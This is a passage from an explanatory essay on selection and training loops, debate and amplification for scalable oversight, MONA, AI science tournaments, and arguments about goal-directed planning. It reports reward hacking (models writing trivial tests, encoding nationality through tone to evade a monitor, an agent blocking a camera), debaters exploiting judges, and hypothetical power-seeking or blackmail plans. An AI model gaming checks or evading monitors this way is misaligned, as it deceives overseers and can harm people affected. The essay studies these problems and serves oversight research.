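Continued gains from repeated rounds of selection and training are well established in games, where the search plays much better than the model being trained and the winner is known for certain. Language models have also improved over several rounds, but these examples don't isolate the effect of repeated selection and training, and four or five rounds are too few to show much about what would happen after twenty.

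### Fewer distinct outputs

Training on winners also removes alternatives. Suppose half of the generator's letters are firm and half are conciliatory, and the judge always prefers the firm ones. With n = 4, a conciliatory letter wins only if all four candidates are conciliatory, which happens 6% of the time. If the generator learns to reproduce the mix of winners exactly, only one letter in 65,536 is conciliatory after a second round of training. A tenant whose landlord reacts badly to threats could once have found a suitable letter within a few drafts, but now she almost certainly won't. If the company had used best-of-n without retraining, half of the drafts would still be conciliatory, and she could choose one of them.

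Users noticed something like this in text-davinci-002. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) reported that the model's predictions were much more confident, and its outputs less varied, than those of davinci, OpenAI's original GPT-3 model. The post originally attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but its author withdrew that explanation after learning that OpenAI had probably trained the model another way.

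*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* then compared several models and found that text-davinci-002 had lost more variety than a model trained by reinforcement learning. A commenter on the post was unconvinced, pointing out that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, which were trained with reinforcement learning, kept writing rhyming poems even when told not to. The models differed in their training data as well as their methods, so neither observation settles which method narrows the outputs more. Both are compatible with the view that selection itself causes much of the narrowing.

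A company can partly compensate by raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely when it is above 1. For the trained Llama 2 chat model, the best of 10 to 100 candidates scored highest at a temperature of 1.2 to 1.3. But a higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely, and it may not bring back a whole approach that training has made extremely rare.

### New abilities or old ones made more likely

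The loss of variety raises the question of whether training on successes teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it solve familiar ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues studied this with reinforcement learning on problems that software can check. The model writes several answers, the software marks them, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This resembles the loop, except that the model also learns from its failures and is updated continuously.

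*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. As training continued, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

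To check whether lucky guesses had inflated the starting models' coverage in mathematics, the researchers read the reasoning for the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The starting model had solved 25 of these, and 24 had at least one sound solution. The trained model had also solved 25, and 23 had at least one sound solution. Programming problems, where lucky guesses are rare, showed a similar pattern.

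They also found that the starting models were already reasonably likely to produce the trained models' solutions, and concluded that this kind of training mostly makes existing solutions easier to find. Training a weaker model on a stronger model's solutions, however, let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

The researchers limit this conclusion to the training methods of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position for training with a curriculum, which presents problems in a planned order. The order could plausibly help because, if the model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a few dozen candidates will almost never include a success to learn from. Practice on easier problems might raise that rate to one in a hundred, and selection could then find successes to train on.

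Other researchers have changed the training method. Cognizant's *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes experiments with evolution strategies, which make small random changes to a model's parameters, test many altered copies, and move the parameters towards the changes that scored well. This method selects among versions of the model instead of among its answers. The table shows how many problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained and lost in training. A gain is a problem that only the trained model solved within the allowed attempts, and a loss is one that only the starting model solved within them.

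| Problem set | Evolution strategies: gained | Lost | Reinforcement learning: gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 15 | 33 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 6 | 16 | 40 |

Reinforcement learning made 52 problems solvable that had been out of reach but lost 106 others, so it narrowed coverage overall, as Yue and colleagues found. Evolution strategies gained 84 and lost 24. These results come from the developer, Cognizant, and cover only mathematics. Cognizant acknowledges that reinforcement learning remained competitive for some combinations of model and problem set.

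Part of the disagreement comes from the number of attempts. If a starting model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, a test with 128 attempts will find a solution only about 1% of the time. If training then raises the success rate to 50%, solving the problem will look like a new ability on that test. A test with 100,000 attempts would show that the starting model could already solve it. For someone who can make only a few attempts, the improvement is equally valuable whether or not the ability is new. The loss of coverage matters most to someone who can draw hundreds of candidates and has a judge accurate enough to find the rare correct one.

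### When the generator judges itself

When a proof checker is the judge, the loop can continue for as long as the generator sometimes finds new proofs. In many plans for self-improvement, the generator judges its own candidates instead, so progress depends on what kind of errors it makes as a judge.

Let $t$ and $f$ again be the judge's chances of accepting a right and a wrong answer, and suppose that training makes the generator imitate the accepted answers perfectly. If the judge errs afresh every time it sees an answer, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by $t/f$. After $k$ rounds, the share of right answers, $p_k$, satisfies

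$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\left(\frac tf\right)^k.$$

With $p_0=1\%$, $t=1$ and $f=10\%$, success rises to 9%, then 50%, then 91%. Even a mediocre judge is enough.

If the judge instead always accepts the same tenth of the wrong answers, the first round again raises success to 9%. After that, every wrong answer the generator writes is one the judge accepts, so further rounds leave success at 9%.

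A model that judges its own work probably makes many errors of this second kind, because it misses the same mistakes when judging as when writing. Iyengar found that nine verdicts were hardly better than one on MATH-500, which also suggests that many errors persist when a judge looks again.

A model's judgments of its own outputs can still be useful for training it. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged its own 200 candidates, it chose right answers more often than it produced them in a single attempt, so training on its choices could have improved it. But as the generator learns, the difference between its chosen and ordinary outputs shrinks. Once the judge can't distinguish better outputs from worse ones, training on its choices no longer improves the generator.

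The judge's task may also get harder as the loop continues. Iyengar found that tests can miss a larger share of a strong model's mistakes than of a weak model's. If training has the same effect on a generator, an unchanged judge will accept a growing share of the mistakes that remain. The company can improve the judge between rounds, but it then needs a way to check that the judge has improved.

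## Letting the judge think longer with the system's help

To help a judge keep up with an improving generator, Christiano proposed letting the overseer of an approval-directed agent consult the agent while she rates it. As the agent improves, it gives her better help, and her better-informed ratings improve it further. He called this bootstrapping. It relies on the idea that an agent with plenty of time can oversee a slightly smarter one that acts quickly. The smarter agent can then take its time and oversee one that is smarter still. Christiano thought this could continue until the available technology, rather than the overseer's ability, set the limit.

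### One decision at two levels

An approval-directed agent acts on predicted ratings, and Christiano defined a rating as what the overseer would say if the agent stopped and asked her instead of acting. The procedure has five steps:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. It usually carries out the action at once, but on a small random share of occasions it asks the overseer for a rating.
3. Before she answers, she can ask the agent anything that would help her decide.
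4. Each reply is also an action, so she may have to rate that too, again with the agent's help.
5. The agent learns from her ratings to predict later ones.

Suppose the tenant has an agent of this kind that proposes sending the letter citing the invented statute. On her own, she would rate the letter 9 out of 10. Instead she asks whether the statute exists, and the agent says yes. The agent then asks her to rate that reply, which takes her to a second level with a smaller question. She asks for the statute's number, looks it up in the official register and finds nothing. She rates the reply 1 out of 10, goes back to the first level and rates the letter 2.

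The agent can learn from this not to propose such letters and not to vouch for such statutes. Next time, one question may be enough to expose an invented citation, and she can use the time she saves for something harder, such as whether the landlord has a counterclaim. But the agent will be a poor assistant until it has collected enough ratings, and she learned the truth only because she thought to ask.

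In principle the levels of help go on forever, because the judge could need help to rate each piece of help. *Concrete approval-directed agents* limits this with a second model, the challenger. The first model's proposal goes ahead unexamined 99% of the time. In the other 1% of cases, the challenger can object. A person scores the proposal and the objection only if it does, and the first model must then propose something else. When a person consults the agents during a rating, the challenger examines every reply.

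The number of ratings needed depends on how often the challenger objects. Suppose a rating takes ten consultations and the challenger objects to one reply in 20. Each rating then leads to about half of another on average, for a total of about two. If the challenger objected to one reply in ten, each rating would lead to slightly more than one further rating, and the process might never end.

### Is judging easier than producing?

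Bootstrapping assumes that the overseer can judge actions she couldn't have thought of herself, which is often true. The tenant may not be able to write a legal argument, but she can check whether a statute exists.

Christiano set out three conditions. The agent must be nearly as good at explaining its choices as at making them. With help, the overseer must judge a proposal as well as she would if she were as smart as her assistants. And the agent must not be able to find bad actions that survive every criticism. The first condition already fails for some systems. A drone's controller, for example, can learn to fly well without being able to explain why it adjusted a motor. Explanations matter much less if a person can try an action and see whether it worked.

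Christiano was least sure of the third condition. A rebuttal can correct a lie, but a threat or an attack on the overseer's computer might get an output approved before anyone could object. He had once recommended first passing every output through a slightly less intelligent filter. He dropped the idea because the more capable models could communicate with the filter, so limiting its intelligence didn't guarantee anything.

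A more basic difficulty, according to *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks*, is that a person can't look at two proposed solutions to a complex task and decide which is better. It comes from Ought, a research organisation that worked on using machine learning to support reasoning, and uses the example of a request for advice on investing $100,000 to do the most social good. A reader can say which of two plans sounds better, but training on that judgement would reward plans for sounding good.

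Ought's response was to divide the work. It imagined many helpful people who each have 15 minutes and know nothing about the rest of the task. None of them could write the investment plan, but one could read its first step and suggest a way it might go wrong. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates the method with 351 × 5,019, which nobody has to calculate alone. One person asks others for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, then asks another to add the results to 5,019, which gives 1,761,669.

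Machine learning can replace most of these people through iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification stage, a person works on one step with help from a fast model. Distillation then trains the model to reproduce what the person and model did together. The person gets the new model as an assistant, and the cycle repeats.

Dividing a task can only work if small steps are enough to solve the problem. Ought considered it reasonable to expect that they sometimes aren't, because some tasks may require a person to learn a subject over years. The person who divides the task also needs to know which questions to ask. For example, the tenant wouldn't ask about a counterclaim if she didn't know that landlords can bring one.

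In *Amplification Discussion Notes*, Christiano describes a more limited aim. If the process that designs a solution has information that the solution is harmful, the evaluator should have that information too. If neither has it, he counts the harm as an honest mistake. In the tenant's case, an assistant with the same information as the generator should be able to recognise an invented statute if that information shows it was invented. The assistant can't help if both systems misidentify the statute as real.

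### Whether errors grow from level to level

Dividing a task creates more opportunities for error. Suppose a question is split into ten sub-questions, each of which is split into ten more, for a total of 111 answers. If each answer is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any error makes the final answer wrong, the final answer is right about 33% of the time.

Ought concluded that a system has to amplify reliability along with ability. For example, three people could answer each question, with the majority deciding. If their errors were independent and two wrong answers always agreed, the final answer would be right 97% of the time. But if one error in ten were a misunderstanding that all three shared, accuracy would fall to 87%. Copies of one model are likely to share errors.

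Ought also considered keeping every partial answer open to correction, so that a later worker could fix a mistake and the change would spread through the rest of the work. Christiano similarly hoped that an agent close enough to what people wanted would help them correct its remaining faults. A commenter on the discussion notes found this plausible but saw no strong reason to believe that it would happen, or that people could tell if it did.

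Debate experiments revealed a related problem, obfuscated arguments. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. One debater can break its case into many steps, one of which is wrong, so that neither debater can find the error with a feasible amount of computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes this problem mathematically. The false conclusion may win because the judge sees a long argument and an opponent who can't point to a mistake in it. Giving the judge the opponent as an assistant doesn't help, for the same reason.

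The paper's solution is to have the second debater estimate how likely each step is to be right. If one of 100 steps is wrong and nobody can tell which, a sensible estimate for each is 99%. A chain of 100 such steps doesn't justify much confidence in its conclusion, even though every step looks sound. The paper proves results for its own version of debate under formal assumptions, but it doesn't show how often language models would produce such arguments or how well people would judge them.

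### Critiques and debates

The simplest way for the system to help is to list an output's faults. The tenant's assistant could write "I can't find this statute", and she could check whether it exists. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two early experiments. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found the same for model-written code. The critics sometimes invented problems, so people still had to check their claims.

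Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote outputs that were harder to criticise. Whether a judge assisted by a model can keep up as models get larger therefore depends on which increases faster, the model's skill as a critic or the difficulty of criticising its outputs.

An AI assistant can also improve people's work on an unfamiliar and tedious task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested 204 people who checked debt claims in court cases where the defendant hadn't responded. They decided whether each claim met seven legal requirements, such as stating the date of the last payment. With the assistant, the proportion of reported defects that were real rose or stayed the same for every requirement, and the proportion of real defects that people found did so for six of the seven. People sometimes relied on the assistant too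 much, but they caught most of its mistakes. Accuracy rose most on requirements where the assistant was much better than an unaided person, so part of the benefit came from following good advice.

Debate adds an opponent, so the judge doesn't depend on one adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, other judges questioned a single copy that argued for one answer, right or wrong. The study's five experiments with people had 507 participants in total.

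| Judges and help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant for people, but the final 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic. Judges in the debate group also started below 50%, so even random answers would have raised their score. The group with a single adviser started about ten points higher and could not have gained in this way. Debate still led to a higher final score, but by a smaller margin than the changes in score suggest.

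Carro and colleagues also tested people on a related question that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

The two AI judges in the table began with most answers right, so persuasive false arguments could change more of their answers from right to wrong. Claude Sonnet 4's drop in accuracy was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve the group's accuracy. When similar judges discussed a case, minorities gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The pattern reversed in more varied groups, which suggests that a panel of assistants should include different models.

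Elasky and colleagues studied a form of debate closer to best-of-n. One model wrote a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. The critic wasn't assigned a side, so it could say what it found. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that software could check. The table shows how much the judge's score improved when it heard from the critic as well as the model that wrote the solution. The score gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions.

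| Task | Writer and critic | Judge | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two differences could be due to chance. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a company could test for both conditions before using a critic.

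Where the critic helped, it reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the share of right ones that it rejected. For best-of-n, accepting fewer wrong solutions matters more than rejecting fewer right ones, because accepted mistakes limit how much a larger n can help. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement. For the tenant, one independent critique of each draft may be more useful than a long exchange between two advisers.

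Earlier debate experiments often gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate helped partly because the debaters quoted useful evidence from it. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too. They also cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who measured how well weaker models could oversee stronger ones in four games. For a given difference in ability, debate succeeded most often, but every method became less successful as the stronger model improved. A small step between overseer and agent is therefore safer than a large one, although a long series of small steps has more chances to fail.

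Bootstrapping also requires training on the helped judge's decisions. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments of this with debate. Wells and colleagues improved mathematical reasoning with a weaker model as judge, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's errors. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. A judge who does well with help from a fixed model may do worse once that model has been trained on her decisions.

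### Tournaments of ideas

Some research systems let a model compare its own proposals in a tournament, then use the results to write better ones. Google's Co-Scientist, built on Gemini, divides this work among several agents. Some generate and criticise scientific hypotheses, while another compares and ranks them. Google DeepMind (2026) says the system repeatedly generates, debates and evolves hypotheses. Unlike in a single round of best-of-n, later candidates can build on earlier winners.

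These tournaments often use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two ideas have ratings $r_A$ and $r_B$, the expected chance that A wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_B-r_A)/400}}.$$

Under Elo, an output has a 50% chance of beating an opponent with the same rating and a 91% chance of beating one rated 400 points lower. After each comparison, the winner gains points and the loser loses the same number, with more points transferred when the result is surprising. *EvoScientist* (2026) describes a similar system that uses Elo because comparing two ideas doesn't require a judge whose scores have a consistent meaning. The ratings can also be stable when individual verdicts are noisy. The system records which directions worked or failed and consults that record when it next looks for ideas.

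The number of pairs to compare grows quickly as candidates are added. *Robin* (2025) describes a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that compares every pair when there are up to 25 hypotheses, which takes at most 300 comparisons. For larger sets, the system samples 300 pairs at random. With 100 hypotheses, each would appear in only about six comparisons, so the order near the top may depend partly on luck.

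Robin's judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Experts first compared some of Robin's proposals, and another model used their verdicts to write the judge's instructions. When shown the same pair again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, while human experts did so 61% of the time. This makes the ranking more repeatable, but it doesn't show that the model chose better hypotheses, because a judge that always preferred the longer proposal would also be perfectly consistent.

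Laboratory work provides a check that the tournament can't. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) summarises how Robin searched for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. Robin chose a laboratory test from the literature and ranked candidate drugs by how strong the published evidence was. People ran the experiment, and Robin analysed the data eight times, combined the results and proposed follow-up tests. This led to ripasudil, which increased the ability of retinal cells to take up and remove waste. Google's system also proposed drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia that inhibited tumour cells in the laboratory. Neither result shows that a drug helps patients.

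*Nature* published the papers on both systems on 19 May 2026, and Nature Asia (2026) lists them beside an editorial titled "Why AI cannot do good science without humans". In these systems, people ran experiments as well as giving final approval. Neither the generator nor the judge could control the results, so a hypothesis that merely sounded convincing could fail. But people can test only a few candidates this way, and the tournament determines which ones, so a good hypothesis ranked near the bottom may never be tested.

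### Training each step on approval

Google DeepMind has tested a training method with a similar aim to Christiano's approval-directed agents, though without the bootstrapping. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deal with reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action makes a later one score well for the wrong reason. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for the rewards that follow it. MONA rewards the action at step $i$ only with

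$$r^I_i+r^A_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the program then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, so it favours trivial tests, with a total of 1.9 against 1.5. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the reward for the tests, which is 0.9 either way, so it doesn't favour trivial ones.

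The experiment's results largely matched this example. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but overly simple tests. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. MONA, using the same rewards for each step, produced a lower measured reward but better programs. The researchers had first told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the problems for training to show much. The experiment therefore shows the mechanism clearly but is weaker evidence about how often ordinary models would learn to write overly simple tests.

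In a second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text whether to approve the loan. In the researchers' invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. When the researchers changed one applicant from Welsh to English and kept her finances the same, the model described them more negatively. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decision, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

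The third experiment used a simple simulated world where an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera was meant to end the task after the first block, but an agent that planned far enough ahead could obstruct the camera and push in two, which MONA prevented. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead on its own to do the task well, which also made cheating more likely. With moderate errors, they could still find a planning distance that gave good performance without cheating.

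In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and measuring how well it did. The trained model learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a plan looks good to the overseer before its result is known.

This limits the kinds of help an overseer can safely use. Farquhar and colleagues suggest she could ask a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes, to estimate an action's value. But traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and raise the estimate without telling her why. An assistant that predicts success accurately could mislead her in the same way, so she also needs to know how the plan is supposed to succeed.

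Even when MONA works, an overseer may reject a good plan because she doesn't understand it. In a 2016 match, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. Training on expert approval would probably have discouraged that move. In Go, the rules determine who wins, so giving up such moves gains little safety. Giving them up makes more sense when the measured outcome can be wrong and the overseer can't reliably detect cheating.

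MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Smaller steps give the overseer less to check at once, but give the agent less freedom to find good solutions. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough.

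## Does choosing among plans make a system pursue goals?

A language model that only continues text doesn't seem to be trying to bring anything about. On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone asked *How would a language model become goal directed?* Christiano's answer listed five ways:

1. The model imitates a person or system that pursues goals.
2. Users ask which action would have led to a given result, by having the model complete a text such as "At 8 pm X happened, because at 7 pm".
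3. The model starts to pursue goals internally because this helps it predict text, and the habit carries over to other situations unpredictably.
4. Developers use reinforcement learning to train the model towards an outcome.
5. An outer loop, which is a program that calls the model repeatedly, has it predict the consequences of many actions and selects actions by those predictions.

Christiano thought imitation was the most common of these at the time, and fairly safe if the model imitated someone with good aims. He worried more about the second, fourth and fifth ways because people would find them more productive. He considered the third more speculative but the most worrying, because a model with a hidden goal might behave well whenever anyone tested it. In 2026, the person who had asked the question wrote that it now seemed "blindingly obvious" how language models can be repurposed as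 agents.

### A direction that no candidate has

The outer loop is a form of best-of-n in which the candidates are actions and the judge scores their predicted results. The loop can pursue a goal even if the generator has none.

For example, a cart might sit on a long track with a flag more than 100 steps away. For each move, the generator proposes four steps, choosing left or right for each by a fair coin flip, with no information about the flag. The judge picks a step towards the flag if there is one. The probability that there is one is 15/16, so after 100 moves the cart is on average 87.5 steps closer. Without the judge, it would make no progress on average. If someone pushes the cart back or moves the flag, the cart heads for the flag again. With the same generator, a judge that preferred steps away from the flag would move the cart away from it.

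The tenant's effort to recover her deposit could work the same way. If she chooses one letter and sends it, the selection ends there. She could instead use software that proposes 1,000 actions every week, predicts how likely each is to recover the deposit, and carries out the best one. If the landlord ignores a letter, the predictions change and the software may file a court claim. If he moves away, it may look for his new address. The software keeps adapting to obstacles, although its generator only writes likely suggestions.

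People may disagree about whether such software has a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a model's internal states. Researchers can still measure how often the cart reaches the flag after a push, and for safety that may matter more than whether the word "goal" applies.

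The range of available actions matters too. A commenter on Christiano's answer noted that chess programs already choose moves by their consequences but consider only legal moves. A system that can use anything in the world as a means to its end is more dangerous.

### Why good plans might be hard to find

Choosing among plans might be dangerous even if the system only writes them and people carry them out. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) makes this argument in a partly fictional dialogue between Raemon, who wrote it, and John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher. They imagine asking an oracle, a system that answers questions but takes no actions, for a plan to cure cancer. The argument has five steps:

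1. Most possible plans don't work.
2. Most plans that do work involve gaining resources or power, or creating something that pursues the goal, because these help with almost any hard task.
3. Most ways of gaining power conflict with human values. Describing how to gain power takes relatively little information, while describing everything people care about takes a great deal, so most plans leave something important out.
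4. If the oracle looks for plans that are likely to work, it will therefore mostly find harmful ones, even if it is honest and has no goals of its own.
5. A person checking the plans would have to read a huge number to find a good one, and might not recognise the bad ones.

Wentworth says that many people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding that about half are reasonable. Raemon thinks that training an oracle to produce only reasonable-seeming plans might not help, because it might learn to produce plans that hide their harm.

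The second and third steps are about what most plans are like, which depends on how the plans are generated. One commenter compared two oracles that look for a cancer cure. The first can only propose a chemical mixture to inject into patients. It could propose a mixture of tiny robots that seize power and then research a cure, but such a mixture would be extraordinarily complicated. A more likely failure is a drug that kills the patient along with the cancer. The second oracle writes a program to run on a server, and that program would need considerable power in the world before it could treat anyone.

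The dialogue doesn't specify a base distribution, so we can't tell from it how often a real generator would propose harmful plans. A language model trained on human writing would presumably suggest clinical trials far more often than seizing a government. But if developers then trained it further, only on whether its plans succeeded, harmful plans that worked well would become more common.

### Where the argument starts to apply

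In the comments on the dialogue, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with a series of other tasks:

- beat a grandmaster at chess
- write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics
- found a billion-dollar company
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- take over the United States
- solve the problem of aligning AI with human aims
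- take over the galaxy

The argument has the same structure for every task, but it clearly fails for chess, because programs beat grandmasters without seizing power. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem and probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to grant it for the galaxy. He asked what made curing cancer one of the dangerous tasks.

One commenter suggested that a task is safer if it is easy and isolated from the real world. Ngo replied that this didn't explain why the danger should begin at one level of difficulty and not at ten times that level. Garrett Baker, another commenter, pointed out that people can easily confirm that a chess program only makes chess moves, or that a mathematical system only writes proofs. But an oracle that knew about the outside world might propose injuring a grandmaster before a match. Martin Randall imagined a subtler plan,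 in which the player asks the grandmaster about a trip to Madrid to hint at knowing about an affair.

Ngo agreed that a strongly goal-directed system would do such tasks better, but he claimed that a less goal-directed one might still do them very well. He was interested in the first AI able to do a useful task, not the most powerful one imaginable. Evolution shaped people to pursue goals in the world, and they are poorly suited to much abstract thinking, so a machine might surpass them at science while remaining comparatively bad at gaining power. Neither side of the exchange gave a way to tell in advance which tasks a less goal-directed system could do well.

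Baker's point suggests restricting the candidates as a practical safeguard for best-of-n. If the software accepts only legal chess moves, the judge can't choose blackmail, however large n is, but no filter this simple exists for plans to cure cancer.

### Plans that contain a reasoner

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that for many hard tasks nobody can write out a complete plan. A biologist, for example, chooses each experiment based on earlier results. If a project has 20 experiments with ten possible results each, a complete plan must cover $10^{20}$ sequences of results. It must also include what the biologist would conclude from each sequence, even those that never happen.

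A short plan can avoid this by including a reasoner, meaning a person or system that looks at the actual results and decides what to do next. Soares describes reasoners as a way to compress plans. In *dxu's shortform*, dxu adds that a reasoner turns a brief description of the desired outcome into a method of choosing actions, which is what goal-oriented reasoning is.

According to Soares, an oracle given a hard task can respond in four ways. It can find no plan, run out of time or memory, return a plan that includes running a reasoner, or request new observations and return one action at a time, for reasons that are hard to understand. The first two responses are useless. People have to make the reasoner safe in the third case and the oracle safe in the fourth. A person comparing plans may be unable to do either. For example, two plans could both recommend building a system to run a laboratory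 and differ mainly in what that system would later decide.

Commenters explored the limits of this argument by asking whether an oracle could write a book that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, a former world chess champion. The book might contain a sequence of moves to which Carlsen's replies were predictable. Randall calculated that even if each of 40 moves went as predicted 98% of the time, the whole sequence would go as predicted only about 45% of the time. Rafael Harth, who had thought such a book might be possible, eventually gave up on that approach. Soares accepted that some plans can be shortened without including a full reasoner, and he thought that an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer.

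*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (Soares, 2023) goes further and claims that succeeding at long tasks in a surprising world and behaving as if one wants things are more or less the same fact. The cart fits this description, because to keep reaching the flag despite interference, it has to behave as if it wanted to get there. But this "want" is a property of the whole loop, and it is only a want to reach the flag. Soares's claim therefore doesn't by itself show that the generator would acquire a goal, or that a system built for one long task would pursue others.

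Another commenter noted that people's goals often change during a long task. Someone who sets out to find a new job may want a different kind of job by the time they get one. An outer loop with a person judging each step can change direction in the same way, but a fixed automated judge will keep applying the original standard.

### Selection counted in bits

The dialogue's claim about reading plans can be made more precise by counting bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, so choosing one of n candidates supplies at most

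$$\log_2 n$$

bits. A person who picks from 100 plans supplies 6.6 bits, and one who picks from 1,000 supplies about 10. Each tenfold increase in the number of plans adds only 3.3. (The KL divergence for n = 1,000 is slightly lower, at 5.91 nats or 8.5 bits, because best-of-n doesn't always return an output from the top thousandth.)

One commenter compared a case where 1% of plans are good with one where 0.00000001% are. Finding a good plan takes about 7 bits of selection in the first case and 33 in the second, which the commenter didn't consider a fundamental difference. A second commenter objected that a person might need ten hours to evaluate each plan, so evaluating $10^8$ plans would take about 100,000 years. But 0.00000001% is one plan in $10^{10}$, and evaluating that many would take about 11 million years. Even 1,000 plans, which give about ten bits, would take about five years of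 full-time work, so ten bits is close to the most that one careful reader could supply.

A learned judge removes this limit on reading. The first commenter proposed training a reward model on a person's judgments and then using it for reinforcement learning. If the reward model took a hundredth of a second to score each plan, 1,000 copies could score $10^{10}$ plans in about 28 hours.

This training can start before the person has found a good plan, because comparisons between bad plans are informative too. The commenter's example was an experiment in which people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by choosing which of two attempts looked more like one. Comparisons also let the search proceed in stages. If a 33-bit search could be divided into four equal stages, each would need about 320 candidates, for a total of roughly 1,300 instead of ten billion.

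This works only if the judge can recognise partial progress. The second commenter gave the counterexample of reversing a hash function, which scrambles data so that a nearly correct guess looks no better than any other. Checking an answer is easy, but nothing guides the search towards it. Similarly, a Go program that loses 99.999% of its games may lack some ability that strong play requires, and rewarding its rare wins may not produce that ability.

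The number of bits needed is very uncertain. The first commenter later called 33 far too optimistic and estimated a 50% chance that the true figure was between 1,000 and 100,000. Sampling could not supply even 1,000 bits in practice, because it would take about $2^{1000}$ tries to get one success. However, the number depends on where the search starts. Random keystrokes would almost never form a readable letter, but a language model writes one nearly every time because its training has already supplied most of the information. The same may be true of plans, in which case a person's ten bits would be a small addition to what training had supplied.

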